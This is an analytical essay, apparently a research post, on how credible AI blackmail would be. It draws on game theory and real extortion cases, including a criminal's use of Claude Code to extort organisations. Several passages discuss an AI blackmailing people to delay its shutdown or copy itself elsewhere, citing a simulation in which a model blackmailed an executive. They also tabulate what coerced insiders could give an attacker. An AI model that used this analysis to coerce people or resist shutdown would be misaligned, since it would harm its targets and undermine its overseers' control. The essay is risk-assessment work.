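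Publicity also affects q much more than p. Others can see a disclosure after a refusal, but a victim who paid and then heard nothing more will rarely tell anyone. A blackmailer can therefore become known for ruthlessness more easily than for honesty, and the inequality requires both.

Threatening many people at once can weaken the threat if what happens to each target depends on what the others do. The essay on extortion scenarios considers a threatener who will carry out one shared threat unless everybody gives in. Each person is tempted to refuse and let the others give in, and each worries about giving in for nothing because somebody else refused. A blackmailer can avoid this problem by threatening each target separately, but an attacker that needs five members of a committee to vote the same way can't entirely avoid it.

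### The promise to stop asking

The attacker's second problem is p, because the attacker still knows the secret after the target pays. Schelling illustrates the difficulty with companies' "right" to be sued, which lets them make binding promises, even though it looks like a burden. Nobody would lend to a company that could not be held to its word. In the reverse case, a kidnapper would gladly release a prisoner, but the prisoner cannot make a binding promise to stay silent. Both may search desperately for a way to make one and find none.

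No court will enforce a blackmailer's promise to stay silent, because the bargain is a crime. *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (Shavell, 1993) defends punishing blackmail on the grounds that people can then act without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing information secret. Blackmailers also can't prove that they have deleted the last copy of a file.

Whether the attacker would come back for more money matters as much as whether it would disclose. A target who could pay at most $10,000 might expect demands of $500 a month for three years, which total $18,000. Giving in may also attract other attackers, so the first payment can end up costing the target much more than the sum demanded.

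The prospect of further demands can also protect the target from disclosure. Shavell and Spier consider a threatener who would benefit from carrying out the threat, such as someone who could sell the story. If both sides know when the last demand will come, the victim never pays. Nothing would stop the threatener from selling the story after the final payment, so the victim refuses to make it. The threatener then has no reason to hold back after the second-to-last payment, so the victim refuses that one too, and so on back to the first. If there is no known end, however, the victim may keep paying indefinitely, because the threatener would lose the future payments by disclosing. For example, suppose a victim finds a payment 1% less painful for each month it is delayed. Paying $500 now and every month forever then weighs as much as paying $50,000 today, which is the most this victim would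 pay to prevent a certain loss of $50,000.

*Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025) also builds its model around a blackmailer who cannot promise not to demand more later. Blackmail can still succeed, and the model predicts how much the blackmailer can extract. Part of that amount is a "blackmail premium", which compensates the blackmailer for keeping the information secret after being paid.

These models deal with money, but an attacker may want a single act, such as a password or a vote. Once the target obeys, the attacker has no future payments to protect. Disclosure may still be unlikely, since an attacker that gains nothing by disclosing after a refusal also gains nothing by disclosing after obedience. For such an attacker, the chance of disclosure after obedience (p) is naturally low, but the chance of disclosure after refusal (q) is hard to raise. If the attacker enjoys or profits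 from disclosure, q is naturally high but p is hard to lower. The act can also give the attacker a new and worse secret, because an employee who has handed over a password now has that to hide as well.

### How targets can bind themselves

Targets can use commitment too. In Schelling's account, the surest defence is to act before the threat arrives. A man who has already told his wife about the affair has much less to lose from disclosure. A target the attacker can't contact is also safe, but ignoring a threat after receiving it doesn't help if the attacker has already committed itself to disclosure.

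In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980; first published 1960) mentions an old English law that made it a serious crime to buy off pirates on the coast. The law makes giving in worse for all victims, so pirates who know about it have less reason to threaten anyone, though it seems cruel to the victims. His other example is the compulsory secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how he voted is hard to intimidate, because any punishment would be unrelated to his actual vote.

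The secret ballot example applies to coercion by an AI because the AI also has to check whether its target obeyed. An AI could easily verify a bank transfer or a changed password. It would have much more trouble telling whether an inspector had really overlooked a fault, or whether an official had argued for a policy in a closed meeting as strongly as he could. Schelling observed that people who can't check obedience reward or punish a visible result instead, such as whether the election was won. The target may then do everything asked and still face disclosure, which raises p.

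### What changes when the attacker is an AI

An AI differs from a human blackmailer in several ways that affect these beliefs, and most of them cut both ways.

Patience should help an AI blackmailer. An AI doesn't tire of sending reminders, and a long-lived one could value next year's payment almost as much as today's, as a blackmailer must to keep payments coming over time. However, companies replace their models often. The model in Anthropic's simulation was due to be shut down that afternoon, so it had no long future to protect. A target who knows that an AI will soon be gone may reasonably doubt both its promises and its interest in further payments.

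Software seems well suited to binding itself in advance, but the commitment strengthens a threat only if the target believes in it. Harrenstein and colleagues note that a software agent's program works as a commitment if nobody can reprogram it while it is running. An AI could set up an automatic release it can't cancel, or a criminal could give up control of the decision to an AI agent, much like Schelling's hired agent. However, a threatened employee can't inspect the attacker's code, and anyone can claim to have set up such a release. A language model's commitment is less credible than a simple program's, because somebody might change the instructions its behaviour depends on, and even an expert can't confirm a commitment by examining the numbers that make up the model.

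The essay on extortion scenarios considers an AI that predicts humans perfectly but is opaque to them. Some people have argued that this would help the humans. A person could firmly decide never to give in, and the AI would see that the decision was real and that a threat would be wasted. The person could not see the AI's commitments. The argument requires people who can make such a decision and stick to it, and an AI that predicts much better than early advanced AI probably could. The essay leaves open who would benefit if both sides could read each other's source code.

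When copies of a model behave consistently, one copy's reputation can extend to the others. If a thousand copies run with the same instructions, what one does is good evidence of what the others will do, whereas one gang member's ruthlessness reveals little about the rest of the gang. A single disclosure could therefore raise q for every target, but the threat could also collapse if victims learn that one copy backed down. Researchers could run the same model through many simulated refusals to see how often it follows through, which nobody can do with a human blackmailer. Neither the simulations nor another copy's behavior would be conclusive, though, because copies with different instructions may behave differently.

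An AI risks less by carrying out a threat because it has no body to punish. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) credits the legal scholar and judge Richard Posner with pointing out that a victim can make a counterthreat by going to the police. Suppose that carrying out a threat would cost Alice $500 and Bob $10,000. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it in reply, the threat would instead cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Bob's loss would fall from 20 times Alice's to 4.4 times. An AI that doesn't fear prison has less to fear from such counterthreats, though it still risks being shut down. Its promises are also less credible, because it loses little by breaking them if the victim can't sue or jail it.

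Anonymity has similar effects. The victim can't retaliate against a sender they can't find, but an anonymous sender has no track record, and bluffing by email takes so little effort that people receive empty threats as spam. One commenter on worldspiritsockpuppet says that most people who got an email offering nude pictures of a friend would assume it was a trick to give them a virus. To stand out from spam, the attacker must show the target that it has the secret. An AI that has read the target's mail can do this, so its credibility depends more on its access to data than on its being an AI.

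A target who knows that the sender is an AI may also be unsure what it values or whether it weighs consequences at all. This resembles Ellsberg's third and fourth techniques, and could make some people believe a threat they would have dismissed from a rational human. Others might assume that a commercial model's safety training would prevent it from following through. If the AI poses as a human, it is as believable as any anonymous criminal. Overall, being an AI probably does more to make threats easier to carry out than to make promises easier to believe.

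### Fabricated evidence

An attacker that can't find a secret, or doesn't want to search for one, might invent it. AI systems can produce realistic images, voices and documents, so an attacker could threaten even people who have nothing to hide. Before such tools were common, a reader commenting on Econlib (2019) objected to legalising blackmail because a threat to reveal something could easily become a threat to create it. He thought public figures were particularly vulnerable.

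A fake harms its target only if other people believe it or act on the suspicion that it is real. As fakes become common, audiences have reason to doubt real evidence too. Suppose a genuine recording would cost the target $50,000 if everyone were sure of it, and the harm is proportional to how strongly people believe it. If 90% of such recordings are genuine and people know this, disclosure costs the target $45,000. If fakes multiply until only 10% are genuine, it costs $5,000. If the chance of disclosure is 50% when the target refuses to pay and 30% when the target pays, the most the target would pay drops from $9,000 to $1,000, whether the blackmailer's recording is real or fake.

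Real secrets keep some advantage over fabricated ones because people can check them. An employer who hears about the guard's conviction can look up the court records, and a suspicious wife can ask questions that her husband would struggle to answer. Easily made fakes should therefore weaken threats based on photos and recordings much more than threats based on secrets that other evidence can confirm. An attacker with access to someone's whole mailbox has many details that support each other, which forgers usually lack.

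Fakes also make the attacker's promise to stop almost worthless. Destroying a forged picture doesn't help the target if the attacker or anyone else can make another in a minute. In the inequality, p moves close to q. None of this protects the first victims, because audiences take time to become sceptical, and some accusations do damage even when most people doubt them.

### Fear, shame and panic

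Real targets don't decide how to respond to a threat by multiplying probabilities. Schelling defended the assumption that people calculate coolly as a benchmark that makes systematic theory possible, but warned against treating it as an adequate description of them. He also stressed that people can be irrational in many ways. They may calculate badly, hold inconsistent values or fail to take in a message, and each of these affects a threat differently.

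Shame can make L enormous. *An Economic Analysis of Blackmail* cites an English case of 1776 which held that it was robbery to get money from a man by threatening to accuse him of sodomy. The criminal law writer William Russell explained that such an accusation would inflict "a punishment more terrible than death, both in apprehension and reality". A target who fears exposure that much will accept almost any demand that offers some hope of silence. The loss came from the attitudes of the people around the target, and the same disclosure would do many people in England little harm today. An AI looking for leverage therefore has to judge what a particular person's family, colleagues and neighbours would think, rather than rely on a general list of embarrassing facts.

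Fear mostly distorts the target's estimates of the probabilities. A frightened person may treat disclosure as certain after a refusal, even though the attacker would gain nothing by it, and may hope that one payment will end the matter. Both errors widen the gap between q and p. Someone who panics and feels that they have ten minutes to decide may never consider telling anybody. Shame makes this worse by keeping the target away from friends or lawyers who would judge the danger more calmly.

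Strong feelings can also defeat a threat. An angry target may refuse to pay $500 to prevent a $50,000 loss because he won't be bullied, and one who can't bear the waiting may confess. Others freeze and do nothing, which looks the same as a refusal to the attacker. The inequality can't predict how often each of these happens, so that has to come from observed compliance rates.

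## What coercion campaigns run by people have achieved

People have blackmailed each other for centuries, but it is hard to find out how often it works. Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, wondered in 2026 why she sees so little blackmail. Many people do things that would embarrass them if the details came out, evidence of these things is probably not hard to get, and quite a few people seem amoral enough to use it. A blackmailer who carries out a threat also has to make the secret fairly public, so she would expect to hear about some cases. Yet she isn't sure she has ever seen information that she knew somebody had published to embarrass someone.

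Grace has two explanations. Blackmail may be rare because victims know they are being wronged and are likely to hit back, for instance by exposing the blackmailer. Or it may be common but hidden because most blackmailers set a price the victim will pay, in which case people greatly underestimate their own risk. One of her readers suggests that secrets do come out, but look like ordinary scandals whose source nobody knows. Another knows of blackmail that must have worked in private for years, but also has a rich friend who keeps revealing potentially damaging things about themselves without suffering for it, which may mean that many secrets would do less harm than their owners fear.

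The number of scandals doesn't show how often blackmail works. Suppose 1,000 people receive threats. If 95% of them give in and blackmailers expose one in five of the rest, 10 secrets come out. If only 10% give in and blackmailers expose one in a hundred of the rest, 9 come out. An outsider would see almost no difference between the two cases, even though blackmail nearly always works in the first and nearly always fails in the second. Measuring the success rate requires counting both the threats and the people who gave in, and this has rarely happened.

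### The Vastaamo patients

The best count of what a coercion campaign achieved comes from Finland. In November 2018 a hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company. The database contained the personal details and treatment notes of about 33,000 people. The district court that tried him found that he had scanned the internet for servers with open ports and weak or missing passwords (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus, *Tuomio R23 3965*, 2024). Kivimäki has always denied the crimes.

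He first used the data nearly two years later, in September 2020, when he demanded 40 bitcoin, about €366,000, from the company. It did not pay, so he published 100 patients' records on 21 October and another 100 the next day, much like the series of small threats that Schelling described. He meant to continue at 100 a day, but on 23 October a mistake in his commands put the whole database online for an hour and 41 minutes. Connections to the hidden site were slow, and as far as the investigators could tell, nobody downloaded all of the database.

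According to Dark Reading's *Hacker Sentenced After Years of Extorting Psychotherapy Patients*, the next day he wrote to the patients themselves and demanded €200 in cryptocurrency from each, or €500 if they did not pay within 24 hours.

The court convicted Kivimäki of 20 completed extortions and 20,745 attempts, so 20 of the 20,765 patients he threatened paid, or just under 0.1%. Even if all 20 paid the higher price, he received no more than €10,000.

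This is remarkably low, given that few kinds of personal data are more sensitive than therapy notes, the demand was small, and the blackmailer had already shown that he would publish. But paying could no longer protect much secrecy, because the records had been online the day before. (The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that the leak came after many patients refused to pay, but the court found that it came first.) By the compliance inequality, a patient who would have given €20,000 to keep the notes private should pay €200 only if paying lowers the chance of disclosure by more than one percentage point. Most patients may not have believed that paying would lower it even that much. Others probably did not know how to buy bitcoin within a day. The case was also national news, so each patient knew that thousands of others had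 received the same message, which may have reduced their shame and fear.

Some patients may have paid without telling anyone, since a person who pays to keep therapy secret has good reason not to tell the police. Investigators had not finished tracing the patients' bitcoin payments by the time of the trial. Even if ten times as many had paid, the rate would have been only about 1%. The number of people threatened is also uncertain, but not by enough to change the rate much. Krebs on Security (2024) cites a police figure of some 22,000 people who reported threats against them personally, while The Record's figure is more than 24,000.

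On these numbers, about a thousand people went to the police for every one who paid. About 6,500 victims told the court they joined the prosecutors' charges. This fits Grace's idea that victims retaliate.

Catching the blackmailer took much longer than discovering the blackmail. The police, who had been involved since the demand to the company, wrote to him in Vastaamo's name, paid him 0.1 bitcoin as bait and followed the money through several exchanges. The court thought the money had very probably ended up in Kivimäki's own bank account, although an expert called by the defence considered the last part of the trail uncertain. French police arrested him in February 2023 near Paris, where he was living under a false identity, according to The Independent. He was sentenced to six years and three months in prison in 2024. In February 2026 the court of appeal upheld all the convictions and raised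 the sentence to six years and eleven months, according to MTV Uutiset's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki ei tyydy tuomioonsa*. The Supreme Court, Korkein oikeus (2026), refused to hear his appeal in July 2026. By then Kivimäki was free, because he had already served most of the sentence while awaiting the outcome. The police now want him back to serve the rest, and his lawyer believes he has left Finland.

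The campaign caused great suffering even though few victims paid and the attacker made only a few thousand euros. The Independent reports that a lawyer who represented some 1,500 of the victims said at least a few people had killed themselves because of what was in the leaked files.

The district court also described how someone using Kivimäki's login key searched the patient files for important people. The search terms included police email addresses and fragments of the Finnish words for politics, member of parliament and celebrity. The blackmailer then posted a list of police officers' addresses on a forum. The searches could find only patients whose files contained one of these terms. A language model could have read all the notes and picked out people whose jobs and secrets mattered, as the tests on the Enron emails suggest. Kivimäki's database must have included many insiders, but the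 only demands the court found he had made were for money.

### The Ashley Madison leak

In 2015 hackers published data about 32 million accounts on Ashley Madison, a website for people who want to have affairs. The data included names, addresses, phone numbers, seven years of payment records and descriptions of what members were looking for, according to Vade Secure's *Ashley Madison Data Breach*. The leak gave blackmailers secrets they would otherwise have had to find. Cloudmark's *Does Blackmailing Pay?* points out that a spammer who already had the usual tools could run a blackmail campaign with very little effort.

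Cloudmark, a security company, could estimate one blackmailer's income because he always asked for exactly 1.05 bitcoin and bitcoin payments are public. The company searched for payments of that size to addresses that had never been used before, and found 67 in about four days, worth $15,814 in total (SiliconANGLE, 2015). Some people send 1.05 bitcoin for innocent reasons, so Cloudmark compared the number with the normal rate of such payments and attributed perhaps 40% of them to victims, or about 27 people and $6,400. It stressed that this estimate was not conclusive.

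We can't calculate a compliance rate from these 27 people, because only the blackmailer knows how many messages he sent. The rate would be 0.27% if he wrote to 10,000 members and 0.0027% if he wrote to a million. The estimate also leaves out blackmailers who varied their price. A reader of SANS Internet Storm Center's *Do Extortionists Get Paid?* received several emails, apparently from one group, that asked for between 1 and 5 bitcoin. Cloudmark's method would have missed most of that group's income.

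The Ashley Madison blackmailers could offer only an even weaker promise than Kivimäki's. *Extortionists Target Ashley Madison Users* (Krebs on Security, 2015) reported that soon after the leak, several websites let anyone check whether an email address belonged to a member. A suspicious wife could look up her husband herself, but a blackmailer could still threaten to tell people who had never thought of looking.

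Some blackmailers tried to make this threat more personal. One sent letters by post and demanded $2,000, according to SC Media's *Ashley Madison users threatened with extortion in letters*. The sender claimed to have spent several days finding out about the recipient's family and other people in their life. This may have been a lie, since a chance of $2,000 is a poor return for several days of a person's work. The research would be much more worthwhile for someone who could leave it to an AI agent.

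The threats continued for years. Threatpost's *Ashley Madison Breach Extortion Scam Targets Hundreds* reports that in 2020 Vade Secure detected several hundred highly personalised emails in a single week, mostly sent to people in the United States, Australia and India. The emails threatened to expose Ashley Madison members to their friends and family, and one demanded about $1,059. Paying a blackmailer in 2015 did not protect a member from another one in 2020. Trend Micro's *New Extortion Campaign Threatens Victims of the 2015 Ashley Madison Breach* advises people not to pay or even reply, because this might expose them to more attacks.

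Nobody has published how many people paid after receiving the letters or the 2020 emails, which are the closest examples in the Ashley Madison record to what an AI could do on a large scale. An AI might get much better results by tailoring threats to each victim than Kivimäki got by sending everybody the same message, but these cases provide no evidence either way.

### Threats with nothing behind them

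In the most common kind of blackmail, the blackmailer has no secret to reveal. Bulk sextortion spammers email millions of people, falsely claiming that malware has filmed them watching pornography and that the video will go to all their contacts unless they pay in bitcoin. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston et al., 2019) examines how much money this makes.

The researchers started with 4,340,736 such emails that a security company's filter had caught, mostly in late 2018 and early 2019. The emails contained 12,533 bitcoin addresses, but only 245 had ever received money. They then looked for other addresses with the same owners. If one bitcoin payment draws money from two addresses, whoever made it normally controls both. After excluding two huge groups that seemed to belong to exchanges or similar businesses, they had 485 addresses.

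Some payments to these addresses did not come from victims, so the researchers removed transfers between the spammers' own addresses and payments outside the range the emails demanded. In the strictest version, they also removed payments that looked like someone emptying a wallet. This left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments from June 2018 to April 2019, worth $1.30 million to $1.35 million, or about $577 each on average.

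Paquet-Clouston and colleagues say they could not measure the share of recipients who paid. The filter had blocked all 4.34 million emails, so the 2,252 payments came from people who received other copies, and nobody knows how many copies there were. Dividing the payments by the blocked emails gives 0.05%, which is therefore not the share who paid.

The researchers' estimate of the spammers' costs suggests how low the payment rate might be. They assume that the spammers rented a network of hijacked computers that could send 100 million emails a month for $10,000. If the spammers used all of this capacity for eleven months, they sent 1.1 billion emails and received one payment for about every 480,000. An earlier study that the researchers cite found a much lower rate for ordinary spam, with 28 sales from 350 million emails advertising medicines, or one in 12.5 million.

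The spammers would have made a profit of about $1.2 million after paying $110,000 for the computers. A campaign for money can therefore be profitable even if almost no one complies, as long as each threat costs almost nothing. The total leaves out any payments to addresses the researchers didn't know about, but it may include some payments for other scams that used the same addresses.

The spammers seem to have put little effort into being believed. Many emails contained a password that the recipient had really used. Of about 158,000 such passwords checked, 51% appeared in at least one of 21 public collections of breached data. A real password makes the claim more plausible, but the spammers didn't ask for more money when they had one. They varied their demands by language, from an average of $249 in Spanish to $745 in English, but they reused bitcoin addresses across languages and campaigns,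 so they couldn't easily learn which version worked best.

Because they reused addresses, the spammers could rarely have told which recipient had paid. One address had appeared in 3 million messages, according to an earlier analysis. Even if the spammers had owned a video of every recipient, they could not have kept their promise to spare the people who paid. Those victims presumably didn't realise this.

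One person or group probably controlled the money from most of the campaigns in the study, and connected addresses received 88.3% of it. Payments were still arriving steadily when the study ended. So one attacker could already send out blackmail in very large volumes before language models could write a convincing email.

Bulk sextortion also helps to explain Grace's puzzle. Blackmail is not rare among people who can stay anonymous and avoid retaliation, but most of these blackmailers have nothing to publish. This is partly why blackmail is rare in Grace's sense, where someone publishes a secret to embarrass a person who refused to pay.

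### Sextortion of teenagers

Other criminals first obtain a real picture. In financial sextortion of minors, the offender typically poses as a girl on social media, persuades a teenage boy to send a sexual image, and then threatens to send it to his family and friends unless he pays. The victim knows the image exists, and he is often alone and very frightened.

The FBI said in January 2024 that it and another US agency, Homeland Security Investigations, had received more than 13,000 reports of sextortion between October 2021 and March 2023. The reports involved at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 20 suicides. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports from the public and internet companies in the United States, counted 26,718 reports in 2023, up from 10,731 in 2022. It later said it knew of at least 36 teenage boys who had taken their own lives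 since 2021 after sextortion.

These figures show that the threats can be devastating, but they don't measure how often victims comply. A boy who pays or blocks the sender, then hears nothing more, may never report it. Reports probably overrepresent the cases that went on longest or ended worst. The increase from 2022 to 2023 may partly reflect greater awareness of the crime. The number of deaths is probably too low, because some families never learn what happened.

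Applying the Vastaamo rate to these victims would still be a mistake. Kivimäki had much less power over a patient who received a mass email than an offender has over a boy when the offender has just spent an hour talking to him, holds his picture and can see a list of his friends. The compliance rate among these victims is unknown and could easily be a hundred times higher.

### Coercion for obedience

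All of these blackmailers wanted money. An attacker might instead want insiders to do something, and most of the evidence about that kind of demand comes from secret services, which have recruited people by many methods, including coercion.

The Stasi, the secret police of East Germany, had about 189,000 informers in 1989. Its rules allowed officers to recruit people by using compromising material or by appealing to their convictions or interests. Helmut Müller-Enbergs, a historian who studied the informers for the authority that keeps the Stasi's files, found that most cooperated out of political conviction and that blackmail was fairly rare. The files are biased, because officers who recorded a recruitment had reason to make the new informer look loyal. Former informers have reason to say they were threatened, since that is less shameful than having volunteered. Pressure is also hard to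 define in a dictatorship, where someone may have agreed out of fear for their job even though the officer never mentioned it.

Coercion was also among the rarest motives for Americans who spied against their own country, while money and divided loyalties were common. Katherine Herbig's 2017 report on these motives, written for the US Department of Defense research centre PERSEREC, covers 209 spies since 1947. Caught spies benefit from claiming they were forced, which makes the rarity of coercion more convincing. But the sample includes only spies whom the authorities identified. The United States also screens people for secrets that could be used to blackmail them before giving them access to classified information, so some of the easiest targets never get it.

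Both findings leave out everyone who refused, so neither is a compliance rate. Suppose a service has 1,000 agents and coerced 50 of them, or 5%. Its threats worked 83% of the time if it threatened 60 people to get those 50, but only 1% of the time if it threatened 5,000.

The record does show that organisations with plenty of compromising material usually preferred other methods, probably because a coerced agent resents the work, as the blackmailed night guard would, while a willing one may bring information that nobody knew to ask for. An AI that could pay people, or persuade them that its cause was good, might also prefer those methods. An AI that could do neither would have to rely on threats more than the Stasi did.

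### Criminals who use AI

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal it called GTG-2002 had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them by threatening to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

Claude did much of the skilled work. It looked for weaknesses in networks, collected login details and helped the criminal get further into the systems. It also helped decide which files to take, analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal chose the goal, gave Claude standing instructions and directed the operation. Anthropic banned the accounts when it found out.

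GTG-2002 is the clearest sign so far that an AI can take over the work in the early steps of the chain. Kivimäki needed his own scanning tool and years of experience to break into one badly protected server, and then searched the files by keyword. Claude helped with the break-ins and read the stolen data. But the targets were organisations, which can consult lawyers and calculate what a leak would cost them, so the case is weak evidence of how frightened individuals would respond. Anthropic did not say how many of the 17 organisations paid.

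Such reports also leave out criminals who run open models on their own computers. Careless criminals are more likely to appear in them than careful ones, so the best-organised groups may be capable of more than the known cases show.

### What each rate can support

Vastaamo is the only one of these cases with both a reliable count of the people threatened and a reasonable count of those who complied. If insiders complied at the same rate, an attacker who needed five would have to threaten about 5,000, and nearly all the others might go to the police. The rate could be lower for insiders, because committing a crime at work is much worse for the victim than paying €200. It could also be considerably higher if the attacker chose the targets carefully, had a secret nobody else knew and contacted each target privately. Grace's hidden successes, if they exist, would be of this kind.

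| Case | People threatened | People who complied | Compliance rate | What the figure can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vastaamo patients, 2020 | About 20,765 | 20 proven | About 0.1% | Few people pay a mass blackmailer after the secret has already leaked. Some payments may be missing |
| Ashley Madison members, one campaign in 2015 | Unknown | Perhaps 27 | Unknown | Some people pay even when anyone can look up the secret |
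| Bulk sextortion emails, 2018–2019 | Unknown, possibly hundreds of millions of emails | 2,252 to 2,346 payments | Unknown, probably far below 0.1% per email | A bluff can be profitable at a tiny rate if sending it costs almost nothing |
| Sextortion of minors in the US, 2021–2023 | At least 12,600 known victims | Unknown | Unknown | Threats aimed at one person can cause extreme fear and deaths |
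| Stasi informers | Unknown | Unknown, but a minority of informers | Unknown | A service with plenty of leverage mostly recruited in other ways |
| American spies since 1947 | Unknown | Very few of the 209 | Unknown | Coercion is a rare route to espionage among people who were caught |
| GTG-2002, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Unknown | Unknown | An AI agent can do much of the work of data extortion |

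## How coerced people could be used to cause large-scale harm

Almost all the blackmailers whose results have been counted wanted money. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to get something other than money from the people it threatened.

### What the attacker could ask for

Coercion is risky for an attacker because an unwilling accomplice may go to the police. The attacker has good reason to use it only for things it can't get by paying, deceiving or hacking.

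| Demand | Ways to get it without coercion | What coercion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fraud, theft or paid work | Very little, unless the attacker has nothing to sell and can't steal |
| Computing power | Renting it, or paying somebody to rent it | A real customer who will answer the provider's questions |
| Credentials, such as a password | Tricking the owner, or breaking into the system | Access that needs the owner's presence, and an owner who won't report the loss |
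| Silence | Paying the witness, or not being noticed | A hold over a witness who has already noticed and refuses money |
| A delayed shutdown | Convincing the operator that the AI is safe or useful | A delay from somebody who knows that the AI is neither |
| A vote or official decision | Lobbying or bribery | The support of an official who disagrees and doesn't need the money |
| A physical act | Hiring somebody under a pretext, or taking over a machine | A trusted person who is already inside the building and knows that the act is wrong |

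Coercion would do little to help AIs get money or computing power. In the Cold Takes scenario, human allies would officially own the servers and property that the AIs need, so the authorities would struggle to notice this "AI headquarters". The AIs could recruit these allies by giving them valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money. Allies who are getting rich are more dependable than frightened ones, which matters because the arrangement has to last.

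Threats help an attacker most when the act is plainly wrong, only a particular person can do it, and that person won't take a bribe. An attacker can trick a courier into delivering a parcel, but can hardly trick a data centre's head of security into ignoring an alarm she understands.

Delaying a shutdown helps an AI only if it can use the extra time for something permanent, such as copying itself onto a computer that its operator doesn't control. In Anthropic's simulation, the executive could have given in to the blackmail that afternoon and still shut the model down a week later, or a colleague could have done it.

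Some people might also help an AI willingly, because they share its aims or have grown attached to it. If enough of them held the jobs it needed, the AI would have little reason to blackmail anyone. But it can't choose where its willing helpers work, so it could still look for leverage over whoever holds a particular job.

### Threats and bribes together

Attackers can also combine threats with bribes, since a threat reduces the bribe needed. *Plata o Plomo?* ("Silver or Lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both bribes and the threat of punishment to influence officials. For the night guard, opening the storeroom would cost $60,000 in legal risk, and losing his job would cost $50,000. Leaving his conscience aside, a bribe alone would have to exceed $60,000. With the threat added, it would only have to exceed $10,000, provided he is sure that the attacker will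 expose him if he refuses and stay silent if he obeys.

In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, when threats are easier to make, corruption is more frequent, and politicians are less able because the prospect of punishment deters capable people from public life. AI that makes blackmail easier could therefore harm a government even if no official gives in, by deterring people with something to hide from standing for office.

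*Bribes and bullets* (Lessing 2017) reaches a similar view of drug cartels. Crackdowns raise the bribes that cartels have to pay, and cartels use violence to lower them when corruption is widespread and the violence brings little extra punishment. Brazil made its crackdowns depend on whether a cartel was violent, and cartels there turned to nonviolent strategies. Mexico fought all cartels "without distinctions", which encouraged violence against the state. An AI that expects to be shut down whatever it does is in much the same position as the Mexican cartels, since making threats would do little to worsen its outcome.

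Evidence from Italy suggests that criminals turn to threats when bribes fail. *Plata y Plomo* compares similar towns on either side of a cut-off at which municipal politicians' pay jumps. Higher pay led to a sizable increase in criminal attacks on politicians, apparently because better-paid politicians were less willing to serve criminal interests. They were also more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts. The attacks therefore show that criminals tried coercion, but there is little sign that it worked. Physical attacks may also frighten people differently from blackmail.

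### How many people would obey

A simple formula gives the number of people an attacker could expect to control:

people obeying = N × s × c

The number of people an attacker controls is the number whose data it holds, multiplied by the share over whom it has usable leverage and the share of those who comply. Suppose an attacker holds data on 10,000 people, finds leverage over 10% of them, and threatens those 1,000. If 2% obey, it controls 20 people. Now suppose another attacker picks 20 insiders over whom it already has leverage and puts more work into each threat. If 30% obey, it controls only six people, but all six are insiders it chose.

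| | Mass campaign | Chosen insiders |
|---|---|---|
| People whose data the attacker searches (N) | 10,000 | 200 |
| Share with usable leverage (s) | 10% | 10% |
| People threatened | 1,000 | 20 |
| Compliance rate (c) | 2% | 30% |
| People who obey | 20 | 6 |
| People who refuse | 980 | 14 |

All these numbers are invented to show how the formula works. The 200 in the second column comes from assuming that insiders are as likely as anyone else to have a usable secret, so the attacker has to search ten insiders for each one it can threaten.

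The mass campaign is less effective than it first seems, because the 20 people who obey probably include no one whose job matters to the attacker. If 1% of the original 10,000 have such jobs, the attacker has data on 100 insiders and leverage over 10 of them. At a compliance rate of 2%, the expected number of insiders who obey is 0.2, and the chance that at least one does is about 18%. The others who obey could send money but do little else.

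The result is very sensitive to c. At the Vastaamo rate of about 0.1%, the mass campaign would control one person, and an attacker targeting 20 chosen insiders would almost certainly control nobody. Nobody has measured a rate of 30% for similar coercion.

A more serious demand lowers s as well as c, because fewer insiders have a secret they would comply to protect. If only 1% have such a secret, searching 200 insiders would yield two people to threaten, and at a 30% compliance rate, an average of 0.6 would obey. The attacker would then need access to the data of several large institutions to control a handful of insiders.

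### Harm through numbers

A mass campaign can do great harm even if none of its targets comply. The harm to the Vastaamo patients depended on how many people the blackmailer reached and how much the disclosure hurt them, and hardly at all on how many paid.

Past cases give a rough idea of how many deaths a larger campaign might cause. The FBI's figures for sextortion, mostly of teenage boys, included at least 20 suicides among at least 12,600 victims, or about one in 630. At that rate, a campaign against a million people would lead to about 1,600 deaths. The rate may be lower for other victims, because these were young and the offenders often held sexual pictures of them. A lawyer reported a "few" deaths among Vastaamo's 33,000 patients. If that meant three or four, the rate was closer to one in 10,000, or about 100 deaths per million people. Both estimates are uncertain, since it is rarely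 possible to say that one event caused a suicide. Still, severe distress and some deaths are the best-supported large-scale harm from AI blackmail, because blackmail by people has already caused both.

It is much harder to show that such a campaign would paralyse institutions. Bales offers the fullest argument for how it might. In his "polycrisis" model, AI causes several kinds of harm that make each other worse by using up society's capacity to respond. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Bales points out that Covid at its worst left the health system with little spare capacity. Frequent disasters can also lead to "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions work less and less well. A blackmail campaign would add to the load on the police and health services, and it could come from the same computer break-ins that shut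 down hospitals.

The suspicion that blackmail creates might do more damage than the people who obey the blackmailer. If an agency with 5,000 employees learns that a blackmailer controls 50 of them, but not which ones, it has reason to doubt all 5,000, and any odd decision could be a sign of treachery. If the blackmailer also publishes a mix of real and forged secrets, the public will struggle to tell which officials have done something wrong. Bales expects disinformation to cause similar trouble, by making people distrust reliable sources and preventing society from agreeing on what to do.

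The Vastaamo case is evidence that mass blackmail would not paralyze a country. The blackmailer threatened about one in 265 people in Finland, and the large number of reports did not stop the authorities from catching and convicting him. Bulk sextortion has reached many more people without disabling any country. A campaign aimed at judges, police officers and members of parliament could be worse than either, but we have no example of one.

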